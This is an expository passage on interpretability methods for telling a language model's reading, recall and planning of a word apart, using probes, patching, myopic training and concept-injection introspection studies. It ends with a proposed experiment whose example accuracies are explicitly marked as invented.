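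A transformer computes a vector of activations for each token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a second block of units then processes the result at each token separately. After the last layer, the vector at the latest token determines the probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

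### No delay with only a memory left

In Henderson and colleagues' experiment, the dot was off the screen for about 16 seconds, so the brain had to hold on to its position. A transformer has no such delay. It stores information computed from every earlier token at every layer, and attention heads can read this store at any later time. What one head brings to token i is

Σ a_ij W h_j, summed over all tokens j up to i

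where h_j is the activity at token j, the shares of attention a_ij add up to 1, and W is a learned matrix.

So a probe can fail at a later token even though the model still has access to the word. The word's own token still holds the information, and an attention head can retrieve it hundreds of tokens later. Most of the models in Ma and Rui's rhyme experiments seem to do this.

A transformer also never updates the activity at an old token, whereas in Lei and colleagues' recurrent networks the code for an image changed at each step. The code in a transformer can still change when a head copies it, because W may rotate it. That rotation alone could make a probe trained at the word "fright" fail at the line break.

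An experimenter can create an artificial delay by blocking attention. Suppose a prompt contains "rabbit", then fifty words on another subject. If no attention head can read the token "rabbit" after those fifty words, the model can use only the information about it that was copied into the fifty words earlier. Maar and colleagues blocked attention in a similar way in couplets. Because models aren't trained with such blocks, the experimenter should also block attention to an unrelated word to see how much harm the block itself does.

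Even at a single token, a transformer's activity must both predict the next token and supply information that later tokens will read. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, separated these functions by inserting an extra token after every word. The model makes its prediction at the extra token and keeps its long-term store at the original one. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss (the model's average surprise at the next token) from 2.458 to 2.390. A version with the extra tokens but no separation reached 2.410, so the extra computation explains much, but not all, of the gain.

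In a standard transformer, a probe that finds "rabbit" may be reading part of the next prediction or something stored for later. In the split design, an experimenter could test the two sets of activations separately, which is a little closer to recording from two brain areas.

### A written word becomes an input

A monkey's eye movement changes its view, but the movement and the view remain different things. When a language model writes "rabbit", that word becomes its next input, so a plan at one token becomes a percept at the next. A plan probe trained on activity from a whole answer can therefore succeed by detecting words that the model has already written.

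Recording just before the word appears reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Once a model has written "His hunger was like a starving", anyone reading the line could guess an animal. The line break is a better place to look for the plan because the model has not yet written any of the second line.

A model may also represent its own words differently from other people's. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured how uncertain each model was about the next token as it read every model's answers. Each was least uncertain when reading its own. In a comparison across sizes, the advantage was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. (A nat is a unit of uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has about 0.7.)

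Differences in the internal directions matter more for a cross-task test. G. and Lindsey averaged a Llama model's activity at different levels of surprise and uncertainty. The patterns from the base model reading web text were nearly at right angles to those from the chat model reading its own replies. The patterns were almost as far apart when the researchers kept the chat model and the format fixed and changed only who had written the assistant's replies.

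A localizer built from books or web pages could therefore fail on text a model writes, even if the content is the same. G. and Lindsey studied signals about predictability, so their result doesn't show that the direction for a word such as "rabbit" changes too.

### No known sensory or motor regions

Henderson and colleagues knew to look for button-press signals in the motor cortex, whereas a transformer has no layer that does only one job. Its first layers are close to the input and its last are close to the output, but a vector in between can contain information about both, so the experimenter has to invent localizers.

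*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes an approach that other researchers have adapted from neuroscience. To find brain regions involved in understanding other minds, neuroscientists compare responses to stories about a false belief with responses to stories about a picture that contains false information. The picture stories are the control, so they should need the same processing as the belief stories except for the ability under study. For "rabbit", a good control would be a similar word in the same sentence.

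Another approach uses the model's weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores a feature by the input tokens it detects and the output tokens it promotes. A feature that detected "rabbit" without promoting it would be closest to a sensory neuron, and one that only promoted it would be closest to a motor neuron. But a feature could do both, as the features for "accountant" in Hanna and Ameisen's experiment may have done.

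Swapping two units in a network, along with all their connections, doesn't change its outputs, so two copies trained from different random weights need not represent "rabbit" along the same direction. Experimenters can compare probe accuracy across copies, but they can't move a probe's weights from one copy to another without first aligning the two spaces.

### Preparation or a useful by-product

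Probes can often predict later words from a language model's activity. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons. The model may compute something at one token because it will help predict later tokens (pre-caching), or it may compute something to predict the next token that happens to be useful later too (breadcrumbs). For example, working out that a text is about a farm helps to predict the next word and also many words after it.

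Training can separate the two. Let ℓ_j be the loss at token j, and let θ_i be the weights as the model uses them at token i. (The weights are the same at every token, but their effects can be counted separately.) The usual training signal is

Σ ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i, summed over all i and all j ≥ i

The terms with j = i train the model to predict the next token. The terms with j > i train it to compute something now that will reduce a later loss, so only they can teach it to prepare. Wu and colleagues removed the j > i terms and call this myopic training. The model can still use earlier activity at later tokens, but training no longer shapes that activity to help there. If a myopic model does as well as an ordinary one, the by-products of predicting each next token are enough for that performance.

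The first experiment used a made-up task that rewards preparation. At each step, a small network received a random number x. It usually had to repeat x, but sometimes had to give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The easiest method is to compute sin(10x) as each number arrives, although the result doesn't help with that step's output. Probes showed that ordinary networks did this. Even when the sum was required on only 1% of steps, so that about 90% of the numbers would never be needed for a sum, the ordinary network's error was 0.096. The myopic network's error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

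On ordinary text, by contrast, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design had a loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that could not read earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading them. Another model read the ordinary model's stored activity but was trained only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests the ordinary model lost little accuracy on the next token by helping to predict later ones.

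Wu and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with size. They concluded that by-products explain most of what small models do, but that preparation is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. These results date from 2024, and the models are tiny by current standards. The models had also already been trained normally, so the gap partly depends on how much preparation they unlearned.

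Multiplication gives a clearer case of preparation. When Wu and colleagues padded five-digit numbers with zeros to ten digits, the ordinary model got 99% of the products right and seemed to use the extra tokens for computation. The same padding lowered the myopic model's accuracy from 39% to 5%.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) identified a third reason why a transformer can hold information about later tokens. The same weights are used at every token, so a feature that is useful at one token also appears at others. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, probes could read squares that did not affect the next legal move. Preparation and shared weights both helped produce those features, but the training signal from the next move had no detectable effect on them.

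Rofin and colleagues also found a much larger gap on children's stories, where small myopic models had a loss of 3.29 and ordinary ones had a loss of 2.53. Preparation evidently mattered there, but probes for parts of speech did about equally well on both kinds of model. The size of the gap therefore depends on the text and the model, and it is weak evidence about any particular feature.

In Gemma-2-2B, Rofin and colleagues compared how much removing a feature changed the next prediction with how much it changed later ones. A linear map that predicted words up to five tokens further ahead relied less on the features that mainly affected later predictions. They interpret this as strong evidence for by-products. The result fits Nainani and colleagues' finding that the same model improvised its rhyme for the carrot line. But most words in general text don't require a plan, so the result doesn't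 rule out planning in verse or in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning in Qwen3 models increased with size.

A model can prepare information for later use without planning. The value of sin(10x) is an ingredient of a later output, which makes it more like a memory in a convenient form. But a by-product of learning to predict the next word can still be a plan. Features for "rabbit" that arise this way meet the definition if they later cause the model to write "rabbit". Patching is therefore needed to find out what the information does, even when myopic training can explain why it is there.

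### Asking the model

A language model can also answer questions about its own activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Jack Lindsey added "concept vectors" to the activity of Claude models and asked what they noticed. To make a vector for "bread", he recorded activity just before a model answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activity for other words.

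When Lindsey told the models that he might inject a thought, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The standard models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

He then tested whether the models could tell an injected concept from text. He showed them a sentence, injected an unrelated word over the same tokens, and asked them either to repeat the sentence or to say which word they were thinking about. The models did well above chance on both questions, so the injection had not simply made them misread the text.

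In the third experiment, Lindsey asked a model for the word that came to mind after a sentence, but wrote an unrelated answer, such as "bread", into the model's output himself. When he asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually said it was an accident. If he injected the vector for "bread" before the answer, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word. Injecting the vector afterwards, during the question about the answer, did not have a similar effect. The models therefore seem to use earlier activity when answering whether they intended a word.

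It's less clear that this earlier activity represents an intention. Lindsey recorded the vector after the model had read "bread" and just before it talked about bread, so the vector could represent a percept, a plan or both. Injecting it may have created an intention to say "bread". It may also have made the earlier text seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" a sensible answer. A better test would use a vector recorded before the model writes "bread" in cases where it hasn't read the word.

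Other researchers dispute what the first experiment shows. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody changed its activity. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not that someone has altered their activity. The researchers could not test the Claude models this way. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can notice an injection without reliably naming the injected concept, and tend to name common, concrete things instead.

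*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also finds that noticing and naming depend on largely separate mechanisms, though it reports no false alarms across a range of prompts. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and does more than translate it into an answer.

That disagreement is partly about the word "introspection". The mistakes on Singh and colleagues' extra trials matter more for telling a percept from a plan. In those trials the models mistook an effect of the prompt for an internal change, so a model's own report can't yet replace a controlled test.

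### What is easier than in a brain

In an open model, an experimenter can record every activation at every token, so a probe can't fail because the important neurons weren't recorded. The experimenter can also rerun a trial with only one thing changed, which isn't possible with a rat because it never pauses twice in the same state. Rofin and colleagues repeated the training of small networks, with the same random seed and data order, to trace where each feature came from.

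Exact reruns also show how much of a choice the model has already made at a given point. Suppose an experimenter saves the activity at a line break and has the model finish the couplet 100 times, and 60 lines end in "rabbit" and 40 in "habit". The activity at the line break is identical in all 100 runs, so a probe there gives the same prediction every time and can be right in at most 60 of them. The endings differ because of random sampling after the line break.

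Finally, the experimenter can patch any part of the activity and see what the model writes.

### Read, recalled and planned

A test for the word "rabbit" could use all of these advantages. Gemma-3-27B would again be a suitable model. The probe would distinguish "rabbit" from "habit", so the rhyme sound alone would not help it. The experimenter would record activity in three conditions:

- Read: the model reads sentences such as "The page described a rabbit" or "The page described a habit". The recording comes from the last word.
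- Recalled: the prompt gives one of the words, then fifty words on another subject, then asks "Was it an animal?" or "Was it a custom?" The recording comes from just before the answer. Each word leads to "yes" for one question and "no" for the other, so the answer doesn't reveal the word.
- Planned: the model reads the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it". Neither "rabbit" nor "habit" appears in the prompt. The recording comes from the line break, and the label is the word that ends the model's second line. The experimenter keeps only first lines after which at least 90 of 100 reruns end in the same word.

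The planned condition is the hardest to build. A first line about a carrot suggests rabbits even if the model plans nothing, so the experimenter needs lines about animals that lead to "habit", as the carrot line did in Gemma-2-2B, and lines about other subjects that lead to "rabbit". Otherwise a probe for the subject would score as well as a probe for the plan.

The experimenter trains one probe per condition and tests each one on held-out examples from all three conditions. The accuracies below are invented, and chance is 50%.

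| Probe trained on | Tested on read (invented) | Tested on recalled (invented) | Tested on planned (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read | 98% | 86% | 57% |
| Recalled | 92% | 93% | 63% |
| Planned | 64% | 70% | 84% |

The numbers come from the earlier formula for accuracy on a second task. The two words' average activities are 4 standard deviations apart when the words are read, 3 when they are recalled and 2 when they are planned. The directions for reading and recall are 45° apart, those for reading and planning are 80° apart, and those for recall and planning are 70° apart.

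In this invented model, reading and recalling "rabbit" share much of their format, while the plan's format is mostly different. The planned probe does better on reading (64%) than the read probe does on planning (57%) because reading has the stronger signal. The angle between the two probes is the same in both cases. An experimenter who saw only the 64% might wrongly conclude that the planned probe was partly a percept probe.

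If the read and planned directions were only 20° apart, the read probe would score 83% on planning. This would suggest that the model uses much the same code for a word it has read and a word it is going to write. Neither probe could then tell the two apart in a new text. The score would not show that the planned condition contained a percept, because the model had not read the word "rabbit" in that condition.

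Several controls would have to come first:

- Same writer: the experimenter puts some of the reading sentences in the model's own replies and some in other people's text, in case the directions differ as G. and Lindsey's did.
- Input only: a probe on the raw word vectors of the first line should be at chance in the planned condition. Singh and colleagues show why this matters. In one task, models had to report how strongly a stored answer outweighed a false one in the prompt. Probes that saw only the raw vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well.
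- No rhyme: putting the same first lines into prose would expose a planned probe that reads only their subject.
- Blocked attention: in the recalled condition, the model can't read the original word after the fifty words. If accuracy falls to chance, but blocking an unrelated word does no harm, the model was fetching the word instead of keeping a copy elsewhere.
- Threshold and layer: the experimenter refits each probe's offset for the new condition without changing its direction, and chooses the layer on separate examples.

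The experimenter should then patch the whole vector at the line break, replacing the activity from a couplet that would end in "rabbit" with activity from one that would end in "habit". If the ending changes, the experimenter should swap only the part along the planned probe's direction, then try random directions for comparison. If the ending doesn't change, the experimenter should repeat the patch while blocking later access to the first line, in case the model is working out the word again from that line.

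The table also predicts the effects of patching. If the planned and read directions are 80° apart, exchanging the part of the activity along the read direction moves the activity only cos² 80°, or about 3%, of the way along the planned direction, so it should have little effect on the ending. In the recalled condition, exchanging the part along the recalled direction should turn "yes" into "no".

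A successful patch at the line break may work through the words the model writes next. With the "habit" activity in place, the model might write "His hunger was a powerful", and those words alone would make "habit" likely. The experimenter should repeat the patch while forcing the model to keep the original words, "His hunger was like a starving". If the patch still makes "habit" more likely as the next word, the activity at the line break influences the last word by a route other than the words in between.
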